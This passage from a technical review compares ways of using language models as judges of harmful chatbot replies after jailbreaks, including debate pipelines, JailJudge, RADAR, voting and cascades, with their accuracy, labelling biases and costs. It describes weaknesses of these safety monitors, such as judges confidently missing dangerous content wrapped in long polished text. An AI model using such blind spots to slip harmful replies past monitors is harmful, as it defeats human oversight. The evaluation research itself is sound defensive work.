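The first round accounts for about three quarters of the gain. If 29% of the replies are harmful and the judge flags about the same share, a kappa of 0.571 corresponds to an accuracy of about 82%, and 0.733 to about 89%.

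If the 11,100 replies were independent, each kappa would have a standard error of about 0.007, so chance can't explain the effect of the first round. The differences between two, three, four and five rounds are less certain, especially as all the replies respond to the same 100 requests. Lin and colleagues think that small models add noise and accumulate errors when they debate for too long. They chose three rounds using the same replies on which they report the result, which biases the 0.733 slightly upward.

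The version without debate is a fair control in that it has the same refusal screen, aspects and cleaning. But it makes fewer calls, and the study includes no version that uses the same amount of computation without debate.

The team also compared its judge with the multi-agent system from *JAILJUDGE* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024), running both on the same four models.

| Model | JailJudge | Critic and defender |
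|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.433 | 0.523 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.512 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.563 | 0.653 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.555 | 0.733 |

The critic and defender also did better than JailJudge on JailJudge's own test set, with a kappa of 0.684 compared with 0.601 when both used Qwen3-14B. This is some evidence that the method works beyond HAJailBench, but the team doesn't report results on JailJudge's test set for a version without debate.

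The fine-tuned classifiers did very badly on HAJailBench. The best, a ShieldGemma model with 9 billion parameters, reached a kappa of 0.351, and Llama Guard 3 scored −0.006, which is no better than chance. Llama Guard 3's score is hard to believe, because the accuracy, precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report for it on their own test imply a kappa of about 0.64. Different attacks could explain part of the drop, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that judges can behave differently when the chatbots and attacks change. But even a classifier that only recognised refusals should beat chance on a set where most replies are harmless. The HAJailBench team had to convert the classifiers' labels to its own scale, and a mistake in that conversion seems at least as likely an explanation.

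### How people made the labels

One annotator first scored each reply from 1 to 10. The annotators considered only the reply, ignored its style and judged whether it would materially help someone do harm. They seem to have been members of the research team, because the paper describes the labelling as internal work by its authors.

Two models, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, also scored each reply. If the highest and lowest of the three scores were more than 2 points apart, two more people reviewed the reply without seeing the models' scores. The team sorted the human scores into three bands, safe (1 to 4), suspicious (5 and 6) and unsafe (7 to 10), and averaged the scores in the band with the most votes. If the three people each chose a different band, the reply got a 5 or a 6. The paper doesn't say whether a 5 or 6 counts as harmful in the yes/no label.

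People made every final decision, but GPT-4o helped decide which labels they would check. GPT-4o was also one of the judges the team scored against those labels, which could tilt the comparison in its favour. Suppose the first annotator mislabels 100 replies. GPT-4o gets 70 of them right and makes the same mistake as the annotator on the other 30. Reviewers check the 70 disagreements and correct the labels. The other 30 stay wrong, so GPT-4o matches the final label on all 100. Another judge that also gets 70 right, but whose mistakes are unrelated to GPT-4o's, would match about 58.

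DeepSeek's scores reduce this effect because they send some of the 30 shared mistakes to review. The paper doesn't report how many replies got a second review, so the size of the effect is unknown. It could mean that the debate came closer to GPT-4o than 0.733 and 0.759 suggest, or even matched it. The effect probably matters less for the gain from debate, since Qwen3-14B was the judge both with and without debate.

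### JailJudge

JailJudge uses several judging agents but doesn't assign them opposing sides. Each agent gives the reply a score from 1 to 10 with reasons, and a formula merges the scores. Voting agents then read the merged score and the reasons of the agent whose score was closest to it, and accept or reject the verdict. A final agent reads everything and decides. Because the voting agents see the first verdict, it can anchor them in the same way it can anchor a second-opinion agent.

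The formula comes from evidence theory, a variant of probability theory that lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. A score of 8 becomes a belief of 0.72 that the jailbreak worked, 0.18 that it failed, and 0.10 that could go either way. To combine two agents, the formula multiplies their beliefs, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest. For two agents that both give an 8:

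- Worked: 0.72 × 0.72 + 2 × 0.72 × 0.10 = 0.662
- Failed: 0.18 × 0.18 + 2 × 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.068
- Uncommitted: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010

These add up to 0.741, so the belief that the jailbreak worked is 0.662/0.741 = 0.89, and the merged score is 8.9. Two scores of 3 become 1.9 in the same way. Agreement moves the merged score towards the ends of the scale because the formula treats the agents' judgements as independent evidence. If the agents are copies of one model, much of their agreement adds no new evidence, and the merged score will be too extreme.

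Liu and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4. The table gives F1 scores on three sets of human-labelled replies. The first has more than 4,500 replies to many kinds of jailbreak, the second is a smaller and easier public set, and the third has more than 6,000 replies in ten languages.

| GPT-4 arrangement | Main test | Public set | Ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call with reasons | 0.809 | 0.942 | 0.563 |
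| Several agents, merged scores | 0.832 | 0.958 | 0.643 |
| Full system with voters | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.679 |

On the main test, adding the voters and the final agent raised recall from 75% to 87%, while precision stayed at about 95%. Extra discussion can therefore catch more harmful replies without making the judge's flags less reliable. Prompt wording mattered at least as much, since three simpler GPT-4 judges with prompts from earlier papers scored between 0.55 and 0.80.

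GPT-4 and a first annotator both labelled the replies, and people relabelled those on which the two disagreed. This process favours every GPT-4 judge over the classifiers, but it doesn't clearly favour one GPT-4 arrangement over another.

The team also used the system's verdicts to train a 7-billion-parameter classifier, which scored 0.879 on the main test with a single call. But its training data came from the same pool as that test, and it scored only 0.451 on the ten languages. This is evidently the JailJudge classifier that did little better than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

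JailJudge did well with GPT-4 but scored 0.555 on HAJailBench, slightly worse than the critic-defender pipeline without debate. The weaker model used there probably explains some of the difference.

### RADAR and the limits of plain debate

In *RADAR*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that debate between judges is not enough on its own. They start from a 2024 analysis by Estornell and Liu. That analysis models debate much as the proof by Hu and colleagues does, but its reasoning counts against debate.

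If each agent's answer is twice as likely under the wrong interpretation as under the right one, reading three answers multiplies the odds of the wrong interpretation by 8, and reading six multiplies them by 64, even if all six come from copies of one model. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) calls this a shared misconception and notes that the agents already lean the wrong way before the other agents' answers add to the error. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) draws the same conclusion, but adds that debate can strengthen the right answer when the responses are diverse.

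RADAR's own objection is that nothing in a plain debate directs an agent to look for a particular kind of risk, or to change its mind in a useful direction. It therefore gives four agents different jobs:

- An auditor checks the reply against written safety rules.
- A vulnerability detector looks for hidden risks, such as hints and euphemisms that break no explicit rule.
- A critic challenges both of them, for applying a rule too rigidly or for imagining an unrealistic danger.
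- An arbiter reads the whole exchange at the end and decides.

The auditor and detector revise their views after each round of criticism. In the paper's equations, an agent's new belief is a weighted average of its old belief, with weight λ, and the critic's belief, with weight 1 − λ. If the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden danger, the critic thinks 70%, and λ is 0.6, the auditor moves to 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40%. The published prompts call for written analysis and contain no such weights, so the equations are best read as a description of what the prompts should achieve.

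The main test has 800 replies to jailbreak prompts, labelled by three experts. RADAR used GPT-5 as auditor, Grok-3 as detector, Llama 3.1 8B as critic and DeepSeek-R1 as arbiter.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single judge (Llama Guard 3) | 90.2% |
| The four models vote | 91.8% |
| The four models debate without roles, then vote | 92.6% |
| RADAR | 97.4% |

Plain debate beat voting by only 0.8 points, or about six replies out of 800, though the paper describes voting as significantly worse than either kind of debate. Adding roles raised accuracy by another 4.8 points, which fits the argument that plain debate is limited. In a further test, using three auditors and three detectors instead of one of each slightly lowered accuracy. The paper attributes this to agents with the same outlook reinforcing one another.

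It is less clear that the division of labour produced the 4.8 points. The auditor's prompt lists safety rules, whereas the prompt for the single judges and the vote only asks whether the reply is safe. A single judge with the same list might have closed some of the gap, but the study doesn't test one. The 800 replies also came from those GPT-5 had marked as uncertain, which probably made it look worse as a single judge, although it still got 87.2% right.

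RADAR also did better on three public datasets. On one of them, DiaSafety, its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 61.3% for the best other judge. That gain of 17.7 percentage points is a relative improvement of 28.87%, which matches the improvement advertised for RADAR.

### Why the two debate results differ

Luo's debate was less accurate than a single judge in every comparison, while the critic and defender clearly improved on one. The studies differ in many ways at once:

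| | Luo | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Psychosocial, such as insults and manipulation | Help with harmful requests, mostly after jailbreaks |
| Share of replies that are harmful | 50% | About 29% |
| Plain refusals | Debated like other replies | Removed first |
| What both sides argue about | A definition of one kind of harm | Five aspects chosen for the reply |
| Debaters | Keep their assigned sides | May settle on the same risk level |
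| Score | 0 to 2 | 1 to 10, with 5 and 6 for doubtful cases |

The share of harmful replies can't explain the improvement, because a debate that flags too many safe replies loses more accuracy when more of the replies are safe. With Luo's average recall and false-alarm rates, debate is about 11 points less accurate than the single judge when half the replies are harmful, and would be about 18 points less accurate if 29% were.

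The scale is the best-supported explanation for Luo's low accuracy, since debate apparently raised many scores from 0 to 1, which was enough to flag a reply. On a ten-point scale, an argument that moves a reply from 2 to 4 leaves it in the safe band. No one has tested whether the ten-point scale helped the critic and defender, for example by giving them a three-level scale instead. The scale also can't explain their whole advantage, because with a higher threshold Luo's debate would only have matched the single judge.

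Removing refusals first could prevent some false alarms, since a critic whose job is to find fault may find some even in a polite refusal. But the version without debate also removed them, so this step alone doesn't explain the rise from 0.571 to 0.733. The only test without this step also dropped the aspects, the cleaning and the debate, so we don't know how well the debate would work if refusals were left in.

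Lin and colleagues tested the five shared aspects separately, and removing them lowered the score by only 0.009. This gives little support to their view that the aspects are one of the two most important parts of the method. Luo's debaters also worked from a common definition, so a shared rubric doesn't clearly distinguish the studies.

The rubric's content may matter more. *CourtGuard* runs a debate between an attacker and a defender who must base their arguments on passages from written safety policies. Its judge scores the breach of policy and the practical danger from 1 to 3 each. A total of 4 is borderline, and anything higher is unsafe. Adding a second policy document, with the debate otherwise unchanged, raised accuracy on a sample of JailJudge's data by 4.7 points for both models tested. On two other datasets, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 5.2 points.

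*CourtGuard* also tested its debate on replies to jailbreak prompts that people had labelled under one of those policies. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, the debate matched the human labels 91.4% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a single judge that gave reasons but had no policy to read. The debate caught more harm and raised fewer false alarms. But gpt-oss-safeguard, the version that OpenAI trained to follow written policies, scored 91.9% in a single pass with instructions based on the annotators' policy. Much of the debate's apparent benefit may therefore come from giving the judge the annotators' rules, though gpt-oss-safeguard's special training could also explain its score.

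JailJudge's system, run on gpt-oss-20b in the same test, also scored 91.9%. On HAJailBench it had scored far below the critic and defender. Each team tends to find that its own arrangement ranks first or close to first, perhaps because it tunes its own prompts more carefully than its rivals'.

The kind of harm is another plausible explanation. A critic can point to usable instructions for a crime, but further argument about a condescending tone may only make the judge less sure that the reply is harmless. Lin and colleagues suggest that debate helps by revealing the intent behind a disguised request, but they don't report whether it helped more when the request was better disguised.

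Two results suggest that whether debate helps depends on more than the kind of harm. *CourtGuard* tested debate on 180 replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Luo used. Its debate was about as accurate as a single judge that gave reasons, at 89% compared with 90% for one model and 91% compared with 88% for the other. Those replies cover more than psychosocial harm, but the result shows that debate doesn't always flag too many replies on this dataset. On a set of subtly toxic replies, half of them harmful, RADAR was right 68.8% of the time, while no single judge exceeded 56%. RADAR's roles and written rules may explain its higher accuracy.

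The debaters' freedom to agree could also matter. A critic that lowers its risk level signals to the judge that the case is weak, which Luo's proponent can never do. This is conjecture, as neither study compares debaters who can and cannot concede. Running each debate on the other study's replies, which already have human labels, would show whether the harm or the design matters more.

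## What each arrangement costs and when it is worth paying

Every alternative to a single judge needs more calls. Under Luo's settings, a single judge makes one call per reply for each kind of harm, a second-opinion pair makes two, and a vote makes 10, 20 or 40. Each round of a debate takes two arguments and five scores from the judge, so a debate makes 7 calls if it stops after one round and 14 after two. If the scores still disagree, five more scores bring the total to 19 calls. Checking a reply for all five kinds of harm therefore takes 5 calls with a single judge and up to 95 with debate.

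### Tokens and waiting time

Providers charge by the token, and usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. OpenAI charges five times as much for output as for input on its three GPT-6 models. Debate uses many tokens of both kinds, because the debaters write arguments and every later call has to read them.

The table uses an invented example in which the instructions and conversation take up 600 tokens, a debater's argument 200, an agent's written reasons 100, and a score 1. The last column counts each output token as five input tokens.

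| Arrangement | Calls | Steps in sequence | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost relative to single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 | 1 | 600 | 1 | 1 |
| Second-opinion agent | 2 | 2 | 1,300 | 202 | 3.8 |
| Vote of ten | 10 | 1 | 6,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Vote of 40 | 40 | 1 | 24,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Debate, one round | 7 | 3 | 6,400 | 405 | 14 |
| Debate, two rounds | 14 | 6 | 15,600 | 810 | 32 |
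| Debate, extra scores | 19 | 7 | 22,600 | 815 | 44 |

A debate of 7 calls costs more than a vote of 10 calls, and a debate of 19 costs more than a vote of 40. Most of the extra cost comes from the judge, which rereads the whole transcript for each score.

Waiting time depends on how many steps must run in sequence. The calls in a vote can all run at once, so the vote takes as long as its slowest call. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a median time of 1.89 seconds for verdicts from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive GPT-6 model, with about 5% taking longer than 3.86 seconds. If ten calls have independent delays, the chance that at least one takes longer than 3.86 seconds is 40%. A debate that runs to the end has seven sequential steps, which would take about 13 seconds at the median speed and probably longer, since the debaters write whole arguments. That delay hardly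 matters for a benchmark, but it is a long time to hold back a reply in a live chat.

Rate limits can reduce the time saved by running votes in parallel. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a provider's limit of 10 requests per second accounted for most of one judge's running time.

Discounts for reused prompts also tend to favour voting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, storing a prompt for reuse costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later read costs a tenth of the normal price. If the first of ten votes stores the prompt and the other nine reuse it, the input costs 2.15 times as much as for one call (1.25 + 9 × 0.1), instead of ten times. The judge in a debate can reuse a transcript for its five scores in the same way, but the debaters still write new arguments at the full output price.

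OpenAI also halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. A developer can put all the votes for a benchmark in one batch, but a debate needs a new batch for each step because each step depends on the one before it.

Asking about several harms in one call also saves money, because the judge reads the conversation only once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that judging a whole rubric in one call cost about 45% less than judging one criterion at a time for two of the judges and 18% less for the third. The study's main conclusions stayed the same. For a developer who needs labels for all five of Luo's harms, this might save more than any change to the number of votes.

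### A small model with a debate or a large model without one

A debate can still be cheap if the model is small. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, a three-round debate between critic and defender cost $413 per million replies with Qwen3-14B. The same pipeline without a debate cost $124, and one GPT-4o call per reply cost $903. These figures are calculated from token counts and July and August 2025 prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models.

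The first round accounts for 56% of the debate's added cost and about three quarters of its added agreement with human labels, so a developer with a tight budget could reasonably stop after one round.

One three-round debate costs as much as three runs of the version without a debate, or almost seven runs of a bare version without the refusal screen, the five aspects or the cleaning. The team could have taken a majority vote over either set of runs. The paper reports neither vote, so we don't know whether debate was the best use of the money.

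Judging by the kappa, a single call without a debate is right about 82% of the time. If such calls were independent, a vote of three would be right 91% of the time, compared with about 89% for the debate. But repeated calls share many mistakes, and a vote of three improved Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges by only 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. A vote would therefore probably have closed only part of the gap to the debate.

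A stronger model without a debate can cost less and score higher than a weaker model with one. Qwen2.5-7B with a debate cost $0.000162 per reply and reached a kappa of 0.523. The larger and newer Qwen3-14B without a debate cost less and reached 0.571.

In 2025 the GPT-4o call cost more than twice as much as the debate, but the same call to GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, would now cost about a tenth of the debate's 2025 price. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI API Pricing*, an unofficial price list. OpenAI now charges $0.10 and $0.50 for Luna, so the tokens that cost $0.000903 with GPT-4o would cost between $0.000036 and $0.000045.

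This comparison assumes that Luna labels replies at least as well as GPT-4o did and doesn't write much more. If Luna wrote about 740 extra tokens of reasoning before each verdict, its call would cost as much as the debate. The price of running Qwen3-14B may also have fallen. Such comparisons need redoing every few months because prices change quickly. In July 2026, for example, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported a price cut of roughly 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the previous version of the cheap model.

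### When harm is rare

At these prices, paying people to read flagged replies can easily cost more than running the judge, especially in monitoring, where most replies are harmless and even a modest false-alarm rate produces thousands of flags.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies and 100 of them violate someone's privacy. The table applies the recall and false-alarm rates that GPT-4o-mini had on privacy violations in Luo's study.

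| Arrangement | Harmful replies caught | False alarms | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 82 | 1,881 | 1,963 | 4.2% |
| Second-opinion agent | 94 | 1,980 | 2,074 | 4.5% |
| Vote of ten | 82 | 1,782 | 1,864 | 4.4% |
| Debate | 99 | 4,752 | 4,851 | 2.0% |

The single judge's precision falls from 81% on Luo's test set to 4% here only because harm is rarer.

If people review every flag at $1 each, the second-opinion agent costs $210 more in reviews than the vote of ten and catches 12 more harmful replies, or $17.50 per extra reply caught. Debate costs another $2,777 and catches 5 more, or about $555 each.

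Which arrangement is cheapest overall depends on the cost of missing a harmful reply:

- Below about $22, reviewing the flags from any of the arrangements costs more than it saves.
- Between $22 and $555, the second-opinion agent is cheapest.
- Between $555 and $5,149, debate is cheapest.
- Above $5,149, people should read all 10,000 replies.

The single judge and the vote are never the cheapest choice in this example, and with a cheap model the price of the calls barely affects that. With the token counts from the earlier example and GPT-6 Luna's prices, labelling all 10,000 replies would cost about $0.60 with a single judge, $6 with a vote of ten and at most $27 with debate. GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much per token, so debate could cost up to about $2,700, more than half the cost of reviewing the replies it flags.

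The small differences in the table are unreliable. Luo's results appear to rest on about 100 safe replies, so each one that a judge flagged adds 99 false alarms to the table. The single judge, the second-opinion agent and the vote each differ from the next by only one flagged safe reply. Debate's much higher number of false alarms is a real difference, though a higher threshold might remove much of it. The safe replies in Luo's data were probably harder to judge than ordinary recipes and homework help, so a real chatbot should produce fewer false alarms than the table shows.

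If a chatbot blocked every flagged reply without human review, it would block 48% of its safe replies under debate and 18% to 20% under the other arrangements. Losing even a fifth of its safe replies would make it close to unusable, so a developer would need a much higher threshold or a better judge before using any of these arrangements to block replies.

### Passing on only the doubtful replies

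A developer can use an expensive arrangement on only some of the replies. In a cascade, a cheap judge labels every reply and gives a confidence for each label. The developer keeps the confident labels and sends the other replies to a stronger judge or a person. If the cheap judge costs c₁ per reply, the stronger judge costs c₂ per reply, and a share e of the replies goes to the stronger judge, the average cost per reply is c₁ + e × c₂.

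The stronger stage could itself be a debate. If a single judge checked 10,000 replies and sent 15% of them to Luo's debate, the total would be at most 10,000 + 1,500 × 19 = 38,500 calls, compared with up to 190,000 for debating every reply.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a cascade that can also decline to give a verdict:

1. A cheap model judges an item up to five times, each time after reading a different set of examples labelled by people. Its confidence is the average probability that it gives to the winning label.
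2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the verdict stands. If not, the item goes to a stronger model, which has its own threshold.
3. If the strongest model isn't confident either, the cascade leaves the item unjudged.

The team set the thresholds using about 500 items with human labels. It started with a very strict threshold and relaxed it while a cautious upper estimate of the error rate stayed below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the judge makes 12 mistakes on 200 accepted items. The measured error rate is 6% and the upper estimate is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 16 mistakes, the measured rate is 8% but the upper estimate is about 11%, so the threshold fails. This procedure keeps the true error rate on judged items below the limit in at least 90% of cases, provided that the new items resemble the labelled ones.

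On comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. The cascade agreed with them on 80.2% of the comparisons it judged, at 21.5% of the cost of GPT-4 alone, but it left 22.4% unjudged. A version without GPT-4 reduced the cost to 12.6% but left 31.7% unjudged. Paying people to label all the unjudged comparisons would probably cost more than the cascade saved. People also disagreed with one another more often on these comparisons, so some of the comparisons may not have had a clear answer.

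The guarantee would need to change for harm labels because it covers overall agreement, which can be high even for a judge that misses every harmful reply. A developer who worries about missed harm should set a limit on the share of harmful replies that the cascade labels safe.

Li, Miao and colleagues tested a newer cascade. Its first judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. The cascade kept Jev's verdict when Jev's confidence was at least 90% and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts and took a median of 0.15 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18 per 1,000.

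| Test | Passed to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone | Accuracy, cascade | Accuracy, GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 25% | 27% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| JudgeBench | 65% | 67% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| Both together | 31% | 41% | 93.4% | 92.5% |

The cascade can beat GPT-6 because Jev is sometimes right where GPT-6 is wrong, and Jev's confidence is low on most of its own mistakes. The cascade saved less on JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out whether mathematics or code is correct. In a later live test on similarly hard material, the cascade used a stricter threshold and passed 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. It matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the cost.

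A cascade like this may suit harm labelling fairly well. Jev was about as accurate as GPT-6 at recognising proper refusals of harmful requests, probably because a refusal is usually clear from the text. But Jev was much more often confidently wrong when the worse answer was more elaborately written. A jailbroken reply with a long, polished story around the dangerous part could cause the same error.

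The first judge also has to be reasonably good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast judges such as Jev, warns that a first judge close to chance passes 90% to 100% of the items to the next stage and saves no work. The four classifiers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were close to chance on jailbreak replies that another judge had already flagged, so they would make a poor first stage for such replies.

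Cascades are better at saving money than at improving accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also put Jev first and passed its uncertain verdicts to other language models. On seven of nine tests, a cascade matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost. But even with the threshold that turned out best, no cascade with a low-priced second judge beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. The second judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident mistakes, when independent errors would have led them to repeat about 50%, so passing those items on would rarely have helped.

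The costs in the privacy example can also be used to decide when a person should review a reply. If a review costs $1 and a missed harmful reply costs $200, a review is worth it whenever the chance of harm is above 1/200, or 0.5%. A reply is therefore worth reviewing even if the judge gives it a 99% chance of being safe. This works only if the judge's probabilities are accurate at such low values, which is hard to check when harm is rare.

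Harmful replies that the first judge confidently calls safe are the hardest to find, because nobody looks at them again. Suppose the judge confidently calls 7,900 of the 10,000 replies safe, and 10 of those are harmful. If people read a random 500 of the 7,900, they would miss all 10 about half the time. A developer would learn more by having people read extra replies from topics or users where harm is more common, and by running a different judge over some of the replies the first one cleared.
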